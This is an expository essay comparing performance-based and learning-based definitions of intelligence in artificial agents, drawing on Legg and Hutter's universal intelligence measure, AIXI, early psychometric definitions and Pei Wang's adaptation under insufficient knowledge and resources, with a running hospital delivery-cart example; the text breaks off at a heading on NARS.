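# Adaptivity or Capability: Which Is the Mark of Intelligence in Artificial Agents?

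## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence has no agreed definition, in people or in machines. Two families of definition compete in the study of artificial agents (systems that take in observations and choose actions). One defines an agent's intelligence as how well it performs, and the other as how well it can learn to cope with situations that nothing prepared it for. Some theorists think the two views differ less than they seem to, because an agent must adapt to perform well in enough different situations.

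People disagree in the same way about whether a young child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, saw merit in both answers, because the child adjusts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes, including errors of reasoning, that an adult would know to avoid. They traced the disagreement to how soon an agent must manage a task: immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They argued that immediate success is a matter of experience, while eventual success may require only trying a vast number of solutions. They therefore settled on the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows as the mark of intelligence. This answer is based on learning, although their own definition, the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", mentions only success.

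Chen (2026) uses the same case as an objection in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. If intelligence is efficiency in learning, and children learn better than adults, then human intelligence declines with age, which is not how people use the word. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because adults learn some things faster than children do. An adult bookkeeper will pick up a new tax rule far faster than a six-year-old, because the bookkeeper already knows most of what the rule presupposes. Who is the better learner depends on whether one discounts this prior knowledge, as the AI researcher François Chollet does when he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

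### The terms, with one example

Suppose a hospital buys a robot cart to carry trays from the kitchen to the wards. The cart is the agent. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including corridors, lifts, people in the way, and whatever determines whether a delivery counts as a success. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action.

Capability is how well an agent performs a given set of tasks, however it came to do so. Cart A follows a map stored by its engineers and delivers 99 trays in 100. Its capability at this job is high, even if the engineers deserve the credit. Adaptivity is an agent's power to cope with circumstances it was unprepared for by changing its behaviour in response to experience. When builders close the main corridor with a partition, Cart A drives up to it and waits. Cart B, which used to deliver 90 trays in 100, tries other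 routes. It fails with half its trays on the first day but is back at 90 in 100 by the end of the week. The partition is a novelty for both carts, a feature of the environment that neither their design nor their earlier experience had prepared them for.

Whether a situation is novel depends on the agent. If the engineers had stored a detour for this closure, Cart A would have taken it immediately, and an onlooker who saw only that trip could not have told whether the cart had discovered the detour or already had it stored. An agent can also be adaptive without changing its policy. The rule "If a route failed yesterday, try another" is fixed, but its input includes the agent's history, so the agent's behaviour changes with experience.

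Capability is relative too, to a set of tasks. Cart A is more capable at delivering trays in the usual building, but Cart B is more capable at delivering them in a building where corridors close without notice. One can therefore redescribe Cart B's adaptivity as capability at a broader job, and much of the argument between the two views is about how much that redescription achieves.

### Three questions that run together

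People who argue about the two criteria tend to shift between three questions. The naming question is which property the word "intelligence" should refer to. The dependence question is whether one property brings the other with it. The measurement question is which property a test detected when a system scored well.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Every vertebrate with a heart also has kidneys, so a vet who finds one can infer the other, but they are still different organs. Suppose someone proved that no agent can succeed widely without adapting. Both sides could accept the proof. A defender of adaptivity could say that the adapting is the intelligence and the success a symptom of it, while a defender of capability could treat adaptation as one more means to success, like memory.

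Recent writing about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, shows how easily the question of what to call intelligence gets mixed with the question of how to measure it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates "task-breadth" definitions, on which an AGI can perform any intellectual task that a human can perform, from "task-transfer" definitions, on which it can learn any such task that a human can learn, given reasonable experience. It criticizes task-transfer definitions because nobody has fixed what counts as learning, so a system with broad enough pretraining (the initial training on a large body of data) could qualify by merely simulating it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) prefers definitions by learning because they come with an obvious metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, whereas definitions by performance leave the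 tester with an endless list of benchmarks. The speed metric works only if the tester can find tasks that are new to the system, which gets harder as pretraining gets broader. These points all concern measurement, so someone can accept them and still hold that "intelligence" should refer to learning.

### Psychologists already held both views

Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, considered judgment the fundamental faculty of intelligence. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), one of his descriptions of judgment was "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". But his test gave examiners little chance to watch a child adapt. A session could last at most twenty minutes before the child tired, which allowed about two minutes per task. Binet reluctantly dropped the idea of leaving a child alone for five minutes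 to memorize a passage because it would take too long. He also set aside the child's past and future and recorded only the present state.

In a 1921 symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, leading psychologists defined intelligence. Rudolf Pintner called it an individual's ability "to adapt himself adequately to relatively new situations in life", and connected it with ease in breaking old habits and forming new ones. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reprints Woodrow's definition among some seventy others.

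Edward Thorndike took the other side in the symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defining intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". His definition does not consider how a person came by the good responses. He thought a twelve-year-old's test score would predict success at book-learning rather accurately, success with machines, crops and merchandise less so, and success in thinking about other people perhaps less still. He valued a score for such predictions and denied that it measured one general power behind every intellectual task.

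Lewis Terman, writing next in the same symposium, attacked the adaptation view. The German psychologist William Stern had defined intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. Terman endorsed Ernst Meumann's criticism that such a definition gives no clue for judging the value of different kinds of adaptation. That criticism still applies to Cart B, which could have adapted to the partition by learning to leave every tray in the kitchen, where none would spill. Someone has to explain why that would not count as intelligent, and saying that the cart fails to do its job brings performance back into the definition.

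Other psychologists mixed the two. Witmer (1922), in *Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as the ability to solve a new problem but held that it should be measured by whether performance succeeds. In 1923, Edwin Boring avoided the choice by saying that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.

Stephen Colvin gave the clearest account of how the two views fit together in practice. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, he equated intelligence with the capacity to learn. He deliberately excluded instinct, because ants and wasps fit their surroundings without having learned to. Yet he saw that vocabulary and arithmetic tests call for little ingenuity and mostly record what a person already knows. He argued that these tests are evidence about learning only if we assume that everyone taking them has had "a common opportunity to learn" the material. That assumption is fair among pupils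 of one school, so those who have learned less from the same lessons probably have less capacity to learn.

The assumption usually fails for AI systems. Chen describes two agents, only one of which has training data that overlap with the contents of an IQ test. That agent may well score higher even if the other is better at everything else, and training sets are now so large that the overlap is very hard to measure. Colvin's inference from knowledge to learning ability is then unsupported, though the score may still be a good record of performance on those questions.

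### Fluid and crystallized, static and dynamic

The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished two kinds of intelligence that come close to the two criteria. Fluid intelligence is a general, flexible ability to deal with problems, which he took to be innate. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up over time. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallized intelligence, having had fewer years to learn. This makes the question about age much less puzzling, because the answer depends on which kind of intelligence is meant.

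The pairs do not line up exactly, however. Capability covers success from either source, so a high score may reflect fluid ability, stored knowledge or both. Psychologists also commonly estimate fluid intelligence with puzzles such as Raven's progressive matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that continues a pattern. The pattern may be unfamiliar, but each item is a single problem, and a person can do well on unfamiliar problems without getting better through experience from one item to the next.

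Legg and Hutter call a test of one-off problems static, and they include the Stanford-Binet and Wechsler scales and Raven's matrices in this category. A person with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may do badly on a static test that draws on knowledge. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt, which the test-taker has to use on the next one. Dynamic tests cost more, and the longer contact gives the tester more chances to bias the result. These are largely the reasons they have not become standard for people, but when machines are tested, a program can act as the tester.

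Static and dynamic tests need different standards of quality. Testers want a static test to be repeatable, so that nobody can raise their score much by retaking it soon afterwards, but they use a dynamic test to observe improvement from one attempt to the next.

A tester who gives feedback still has to decide what to score. Suppose two test-takers each attempt five rounds of ten problems. One solves 8 in every round, and the other solves 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The first has the higher total, 40 to 31, but the second improves more and does slightly better in the last round. The total measures performance over a period that includes learning, not the learning itself. If the subject is an animal or a machine that does not understand instructions, the tester has to convey the goal through rewards, so a slow start may mean that the subject was working out what the task was.

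### What could settle a dispute over a definition

The two sides could agree on every fact about the two carts and still disagree about which one is intelligent. The kind of definition they use determines what evidence could change their minds. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds. A dictionary definition describes how people currently use a word, and surveys can settle it. A working definition prescribes a use and sets the objective for a line of research. Wang's own proposal, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is a working definition, so evidence that many people use the word differently does not refute it.

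A working definition can still be bad, so Wang judges candidates by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out when trying to clarify the concept of probability.

The requirement of similarity to existing usage means that a definition must apply to ordinary human beings, must not rule out animal or machine intelligence by fiat, and must not be so broad that a list-sorting program qualifies. This requirement alone does not decide between adaptivity and capability, because either criterion can conflict with usage. Chen objects that a definition by adaptation would include bacteria, since they adapt. Legg and Hutter observe that bacteria might also count as the most intelligent life on earth if success meant survival or number of offspring.

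An exact definition of intelligence cannot rely on equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". If intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should also help people determine the degree. Formal notation has limited value here because people still have to interpret the symbols when they apply them. For example, the axioms of probability are precise, but philosophers still argue about what a probability is.

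Wang calls a definition fruitful chiefly if it guides research by separating the features of human intelligence that a builder should reproduce from those that do not matter. The choice between capability and adaptivity therefore affects what an engineer counts as progress, because storing a better map in the cart can make it more capable but does not make it more adaptive.

Finally, simplicity is a preference for a few essential features from which others follow. Carnap gave it the lowest priority, for use when the candidates are otherwise about equally good.

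These requirements conflict, and Wang concedes that researchers weigh them subjectively. Fruitfulness can justify a departure from usage. In Carnap's example, the everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could say more that was true and general about the animals it covered. A theory on which some children are more intelligent than their parents would lose some similarity to ordinary usage, as Chen says, but the loss might be justified if the theory supported better predictions.

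Carnap's work on probability suggests another way to resolve such a dispute. Chen recounts that Carnap asked what each author had been trying to define, and found that some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis while others meant relative frequency in the long run. Carnap concluded that no broader concept covers both, and that each needed its own name. The same may be true of "intelligence", with capability and adaptivity as the two concepts. But if wide success requires adaptation, these two are more closely connected than Carnap's were, and separate names would not explain the connection.

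## Capability as success across many environments

To tell whether wide success requires adaptation, we need to know exactly what wide success is. Legg and Hutter gave the most exact account when they turned their verbal definition into a formula that assigns a number to any system that takes in signals and acts on them. This number, which they called the system's universal intelligence, is a weighted total of how well the system does in every environment that a computer could simulate.

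### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent then chooses an action from a finite list. Formally, the environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's policy assigns probabilities to actions in the same way. This setup does not restrict how the agent arrives at its actions.

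Legg and Hutter gave every agent the same aim, to collect as much reward as possible, and let the environment determine what earns it. The reward takes the place of an instruction, as in tests on animals. They chose this over building a goal into the agent because each agent would then have only one goal. The agent's body counts as part of the environment, so a stronger arm does not make a robot more intelligent.

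Their example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. Suppose instead each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%, so a player who keeps guessing one head earns an average of 0.18 a round. A player who keeps count, and changes the guess when the coins look biased, will earn close to 0.5 with fair coins and close to 0.81 with biased ones. This player's policy stays fixed even though the guesses change, as with the rule of trying another route after a failure.

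### The horizon

An agent's total reward depends on when one stops counting. Legg and Hutter compare two agents in the same environment. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2 per cycle, and can then earn 1.0 in every cycle.

Over N cycles, the first agent earns about 0.9N. The explorer earns 16 during its first 80 cycles and 1 in each cycle after that, for a total of N − 64. The totals are equal at cycle 640, when both agents have 576, and the explorer leads from then on. A tester who stops at cycle 100 will prefer the first agent by 90 to 36, but one who stops at cycle 1,000 will prefer the explorer by 936 to 900.

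An agent that outperforms another can also lose that lead later. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter describe an environment in which one button always gives a reward and the other never does. One agent always presses at random. Another presses the wrong button for 100 cycles and the right one until cycle 5,000, then starts pressing at random. The random agent does better in the short run and worse in the medium run, and after cycle 5,000 both get the same average reward per cycle.

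Researchers usually deal with this by discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle i by γ^i, where γ is a number below 1. This gives the agent an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) cycles, or 20 cycles if γ is 0.95. For the two agents above, the discounted average is 0.9 for the first and 0.2 + 0.8γ^80 for the explorer. The explorer scores higher only if γ is above roughly 0.9983, a horizon of about 600 cycles. The tester therefore still sets a horizon by choosing γ. Legg and Hutter did not want a definition with an adjustable number in it, and they objected to any fixed horizon because some task will always need a longer one. Chess, for example, requires looking further ahead than the five moves that are enough for tic-tac-toe.

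Their solution was to admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then simply the expected sum of all its rewards:

$$V_{\mu}^{\pi} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

No agent can earn 0.9 per cycle forever in such an environment, because the rewards have to shrink or stop. Each environment therefore determines when its rewards are available. One version of the task might give most of its reward in the first 100 cycles, which favours the quick agent, and another might spread the reward over 10,000 cycles, which favours the explorer. An agent's overall score includes both versions, so the tester doesn't have to choose a horizon, but the weights given to the two versions still amount to a preference among horizons.

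Some environments offer most of their reward early. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the largest possible reward in cycle k is 2^(−k), so half of the total is available in the first cycle. An agent that takes ten cycles to learn what to do has only about a thousandth of the total left to earn. In such an environment, a lucky or well-informed first guess can earn more than learning does.

### Weighting by simplicity

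The set contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This leaves out environments that have no finite description, which nobody could use in a test. Random environments are included, since a short program can describe a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all get the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to the simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but a tester would mark 58 wrong.

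To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. An environment with complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of a policy is the sum of its values in all the environments in the set E, each multiplied by its weight:

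$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

This weighting gives little credit to an agent that specializes in one complex environment. For example, an agent with a perfect score of 1 in one environment with K = 20, and 0 everywhere else, would have a total of 2^(−20), or about 0.000001. An agent that scores 0.5 in one environment with K = 5 would have about 0.016. To match that, the specialist would need perfect scores in 16,384 different 20-bit environments.

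An environment can be complex without being difficult. One full of intricate patterns takes a long program to describe, but if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, it is as easy as an environment can be. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor is a principle about hypotheses, and an agent has to form hypotheses about its whole environment before it knows which parts affect the reward.

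### From random choice to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random is near the bottom, because it doesn't exploit even obvious patterns. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is high, but Deep Blue can do nothing except play chess, and the formula gives chess little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe.

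A very basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation, and takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. To detect that it is rewarded only for choosing a different action from its last one, an agent needs a table with more history, such as one that also covers the last two actions, observations and rewards.

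Both of these agents are shortsighted, which shows in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns sixteen times the reward for resting in that cycle. Over the first two cycles, an agent that rests twice earns 3/64, while one that climbs and then slides earns 1/4. An agent that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards will climb, so it ranks higher still.

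AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest on the measure, which is derived from it. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a prior probability of 2^(−K). It drops or downgrades hypotheses as observations come in, calculates the expected future reward of every possible course of action, and takes the first step of the best one.

The coin game shows the mechanism on a small scale. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, fair coins (K = 5) and biased coins (K = 10). It starts out considering fair coins 32 times as probable. Each round with two heads multiplies the odds of bias by 0.81/0.25, or 3.24. After two such rounds, guessing one head is still slightly better. After three, the odds of bias have grown by a factor of 34, so bias is now the more probable hypothesis and the agent starts guessing two. AIXI does this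 with infinitely many hypotheses, which is why no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter cite proofs that it converges to the best possible performance in every environment where a general agent can do so.

They were unsure where people would come in this ranking. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from human sense organs, and they thought it possible that some learning algorithms would score higher.

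### Estimating the score

Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity, K, in every case. Legg and Hutter answered this objection by distinguishing a definition from a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although they can check only for particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

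An estimate is possible, however. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so shorter programs automatically get more weight. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle and ran each remaining one twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They tested most agents on 10,000 programs.

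In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order the two researchers had expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, one that tracked only the average reward of each action, a series of increasingly refined standard learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. In shorter trials the order was the same except that MC-AIXI no longer came first, because its complex model of the environment takes longer to learn. The horizon problem therefore arose in the practical test too, since someone had to choose the length of a trial. The result also complicates Legg and Hutter's argument that an agent with a larger table will generally score higher because it can exploit every pattern that a smaller table can. It can do so eventually, but a larger table takes longer to fill, and many environments give rewards early.

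### Whose simplicity?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness explain that if the reference computer works like the language Lisp, environments built from lists will have short programs and so count for more, while with a language more like Prolog, environments governed by logical rules would count for more. They called this dependence perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure.

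Suppose agent X scores 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a sorting game, and agent Y does the reverse. On one reference computer, the maze takes 5 bits to describe and the game takes 8, and X's overall score is more than four times Y's. On another computer the lengths are swapped, and Y outscores X by the same factor.

Legg and Hutter pointed out that changing the reference computer lengthens any program by at most the length of a translator from one language to the other. But because that length is in an exponent, a translator of only 100 bits could change the weights by a factor of about 10^30, and a sufficiently contrived reference computer can make any program come out as optimal. Legg and Hutter expected the problem to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference computer was simple, but admitted that they had no elegant general solution. When Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols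 their machine used and the order of its outputs, the results stayed qualitatively the same, which is only mildly reassuring because they tested variants of a single machine.

A deeper objection is that simple environments may not deserve extra weight in any language. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and Manski welcome the idea of relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, scientists find simple and complex things side by side at every scale. Good arguments for simplicity exist in machine learning, but they concern how well a method's predictions carry over to new data and do not assume that the truth is simple.

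Part of the weighting needs no such belief. Only finitely many programs have any given length, and the weights must add up to a finite total, so any scheme must eventually give very little weight to long programs. Unequal weighting also lets Legg and Hutter avoid the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts the same. But neither point is a reason for the weight to halve with every bit, and halving has odd consequences. A program that simulated a working hospital might be millions of bits long. The ability to run the hospital well would then add practically nothing to an agent's score, except to the extent that it also helped the agent in much simpler environments. Legg and Veness suggested a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would count in proportion to how often it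 comes up. Such a machine would be much harder to build, and its builders would need to know which environments are likely, which Dominitz and Manski think cannot be inferred from simplicity.

### Where adaptation comes in

The formula has no term for learning, but Legg and Hutter thought it accounted for learning implicitly. They based their definition on those of psychologists, many of whom stressed learning and adaptation. They took this emphasis to imply that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. An agent facing a wide range of unknown environments needs a way to find out which one it is in.

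They compared their definition with a statement by 52 experts that listed reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning from experience. An agent without one of these capacities would succeed in fewer environments, so they considered the whole list implicit in their definition. They described intelligence as the effect of such capacities, so an agent that got the same results from a faculty no human has would be just as intelligent.

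Legg and Hutter used Deep Blue as an example of a system without flexibility. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. In their 2006 paper, they added that an intelligent agent may not be the best in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn. It will often lose to a specialist in the environment the specialist was built for. However, the claim that an agent needs to adapt to get a high total score across environments is an inference from their formula and needs a separate argument.

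### Whether to count resources

Many definitions of intelligence mention limited time or computing power. Legg and Hutter considered this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If such limits are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them and a definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also do not usually judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not seem more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

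They did not object to computational efficiency as an engineering goal, but suggested measuring it separately, as intelligence per unit of computation. Their measure does reflect data efficiency, since an agent that learns from less data starts collecting reward sooner.

Wang, who makes limited resources part of his own definition, replied that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or not. He added that people don't usually consider it intelligent to go through every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. He admired the definition's exactness and simplicity, but thought it did worse on Carnap's other two requirements, similarity to ordinary usage and fruitfulness.

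The rat seems to show that brain size should not count, but Wang's argument is mainly about time, and the "superfluous" half of the dilemma does not refute that part of it. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment waits for the agent to move. A program can think for a thousand years between moves without losing reward, whereas a hospital cart that thought for an hour would deliver cold food. The score therefore does not automatically reflect real limits on time. Legg and Veness found that MC-AIXI scored higher the more simulations it ran before each move, and none of that extra computation counted against it.

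Wang also objected, less convincingly, that if the environment is a computable probability distribution, an agent's actions can change its rewards but never the environment. But an agent that climbs the slide is at the top afterwards, and the rewards it can get next depend on that. Only the rule for how the environment responds to the agent stays fixed, and that rule can be as complicated as one likes.

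### Plainer definitions by performance

Simpler definitions also judge intelligence by performance. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it "the ability to solve hard problems". In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. These definitions are clearly useful in practice, but Wang asks why the chosen problems require intelligence and others do not. If every problem requires it, AI is just another word for computing. If only the problems that humans alone can solve require it, a problem stops counting as soon as a program solves it.

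The employment test also doesn't specify whether a single system has to do all the jobs. A company could pass much of it with a thousand separate programs, each useless outside its own job. Legg and Hutter similarly objected that a computer could do well on human IQ tests with only a set of algorithms for answering IQ questions.

John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes success that comes from strength or good equipment. It remains unclear what it takes to have a goal. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, argued that this depends partly on the observer. A thermostat's owner thinks of it as trying to keep the room warm, while a repairer thinks of it in terms of its parts. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning,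 proposed that a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it in terms of outcomes than mechanisms. Matuschak notes in *Rich Sutton* that Sutton borrowed this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, whether something is intelligent can depend on how much the observer knows about how it works. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by putting the goal in the environment, as a reward that an agent receives whether or not anyone thinks of it as wanting anything.

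Recent definitions of AGI mostly compare it with human performance. According to *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, by Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, Legg himself now defines AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus complained that this standard differed from the one he and Legg had publicly discussed a year earlier. Both versions replace the weighting by simplicity with a list of things people do, which makes the definition far easier to apply but loses the universality that Legg and Hutter wanted.

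Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), grade systems by how broad their abilities are and how they compare with skilled adults. A "competent" system, for example, does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score it on ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence that grew partly out of Cattell's work. Both proposals judge systems by what they can do, and both count adaptivity as one of those capabilities. *Levels of AGI* treats the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, while *A Definition of AGI* includes storing new information in long-term memory as one of its ten abilities and scores it separately.

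Some researchers think machines already meet the standard of human performance. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* in Daily Nous, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen conclude in a *Nature* commentary that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Others who define AGI by performance can still disagree with them about how many tasks count and how well a system must do on each.

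### Behaviour and process

All these definitions measure an agent by its behavior. Legg and Hutter said that if an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care how, and even an impossibly large table of stored answers would count. They replied similarly to people who asked about understanding, creativity or consciousness. They argued that such a quality matters to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines only if it affects performance in some environment, in which case their measure already reflects it.

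One problem with this approach is that it makes intelligence beneficial by definition. Ordinarily, it makes sense to ask whether being smarter could leave an agent worse off overall. For example, people who must decide whom to trust may make better offers to someone visibly too simple to deceive them than to a clever schemer. If intelligence means good memory, planning and abstraction, the schemer is more intelligent and does worse because of it. But the simple person is oddly the more intelligent one if intelligence means success across the relevant environments and that success mostly depends on being trusted.

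A defender can answer that such cases matter only if one picks the environments to suit them. Over a wide enough range, better memory and planning should nearly always help, and if some extra faculty did make an agent do worse overall, one could accept that it had made the agent less intelligent. This is a reasonable answer about how to rank agents. But even if a definition by process and a definition by success ranked every possible agent in the same order, the definition by process would be more useful for building an intelligent agent or predicting what it would do in an untried environment, because it would describe what happens inside the agent between observation and action.

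## Adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources

Since 1995, the computer scientist Pei Wang has defended a process-based definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. He started from a difference between minds and ordinary programs. A programmer usually states a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds a procedure that computes it, and has a machine run the procedure on every case. That approach fails if nobody can state the problem so exactly, if nobody has found a procedure, or if the procedure takes more time than is available. People deal with such problems every day, imperfectly but well enough to get by, and Wang took this ability to be what "intelligence" refers to.

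### When knowledge and resources are insufficient

For Wang, a system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. Under his assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), a system normally lacks at least one of these. Specifically, he requires the system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open to new tasks.

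A finite system has a roughly constant speed and amount of memory over any given period. Every physical machine is finite, but Wang also means that the system must choose how to use its limited processing time and memory. Working in real time means that a new task can arrive at any moment, even when the system is busy, and that every task has a deadline or at least loses value with delay. An open system accepts any task its inputs can receive, including tasks it cannot yet handle, and has to cope with information that contradicts its beliefs. A cart without a microphone can still be open, even though it cannot respond to speech.

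Openness makes AIKR stricter than bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people make decisions with limited information and time. Wang points out that limited knowledge may still be sufficient for some problems. A system could therefore stay within its limits by handling only those problems, as a chess program in effect does.

Wang argues that a system can solve a task even though its knowledge and resources were insufficient when it began. He is replying to the objection that solving the task shows they were sufficient. His reply seems right, since a detective who names the culprit on Friday did not know who it was on Monday. Wang allows that a system has everything it needs for some very simple tasks, but he thinks those tasks don't call for intelligence.

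Under AIKR, a system can never be sure that its answer is correct or the best possible. The future may differ from everything it has experienced, and time pressure forces it to skip possibilities it knows are relevant. It can still do better or worse with the experience and time it has. Wang uses "relative rationality" to mean doing the best possible with that experience and time.

### Adaptation as an attempt

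Wang says a system adapts when it uses its past experience to predict what will happen, and its limited resources to meet unlimited demands. He counts only changes within one system's lifetime. A species also adapts, but its variations arise regardless of experience, and selection later keeps some of them.

More controversially, he counts an adjustment as adaptive if the system's past experience supports it, even if it makes things worse. For example, Cart B might learn over two weeks that the east lift is free at noon and start using it then. If the hospital later moves the staff's lunch hour, the lift will be full at noon and the trays will arrive cold, but the cart has still adapted. A cart that avoids a closure only because a steering fault sends it down a clear corridor has not adapted.

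Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* turns this idea into a test of whether the system would reach its goal if the future were consistent with its experience. For Cart B, that means restoring the original lunch hour and checking whether the cart reaches its goal. The test distinguishes learning from luck, which a record of actual deliveries does not always do.

However, the tester has to decide what would be consistent with the past. Suppose a corridor is closed on Monday, Wednesday and Friday and open on Tuesday and Thursday. One cart predicts that the alternation will continue and plans to use the corridor on Saturday. Another predicts a closure three days in five and plans a detour. Both predictions fit the record, so the tester has to choose between them to say which cart would succeed. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 raised the same problem, which Legg and Hutter handled by favouring simplicity.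 Wang says only that the future must resemble the past "in the relevant aspects", so the tester still has to decide which aspects are relevant.

The test also depends on success, because judging whether a system would reach its goal requires knowing the goal. This gives Wang an answer to Terman's complaint that adaptation provides no standard for judging different adaptations. A cart that learned to leave every tray in the kitchen would fail at delivery even if the future were exactly like the past. But this answer works only because someone has specified delivery as the goal. Wang's definition therefore doesn't require a system to actually succeed, but it still depends on whether the system would succeed if the future were like the past.

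### Constant ability as the opposite

If adaptation is an attempt, a system can fail and still be intelligent. Wang says the opposite of intelligence is a constant ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. The more intelligent of two systems may therefore be the less capable.

He expects an instinctive system to do better than an intelligent one in a nearly static environment, because instinctive systems are usually simpler and more efficient. Neither works in a completely unpredictable environment. An intelligent system has the advantage when the environment changes, but not too fast or too radically.

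Which of the two carts delivers more depends on how long the main corridor is closed. Suppose each cart is given 100 trays a day for 100 days, and the corridor closes for part of that time. Cart A delivers 99 a day while the corridor is open and none while it is closed. Cart B delivers 90 a day, except in the first week of the closure, when it averages 70. If the closure lasts one week, Cart A delivers 9,207 trays and Cart B delivers 8,860. If it lasts two weeks, Cart A's total falls to 8,514 while Cart B's stays at 8,860. A hospital that expects only short closures should buy Cart A. Wang would not object, since he recommends against using his own system wherever a designer already has an efficient solution.

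### One task in NARS

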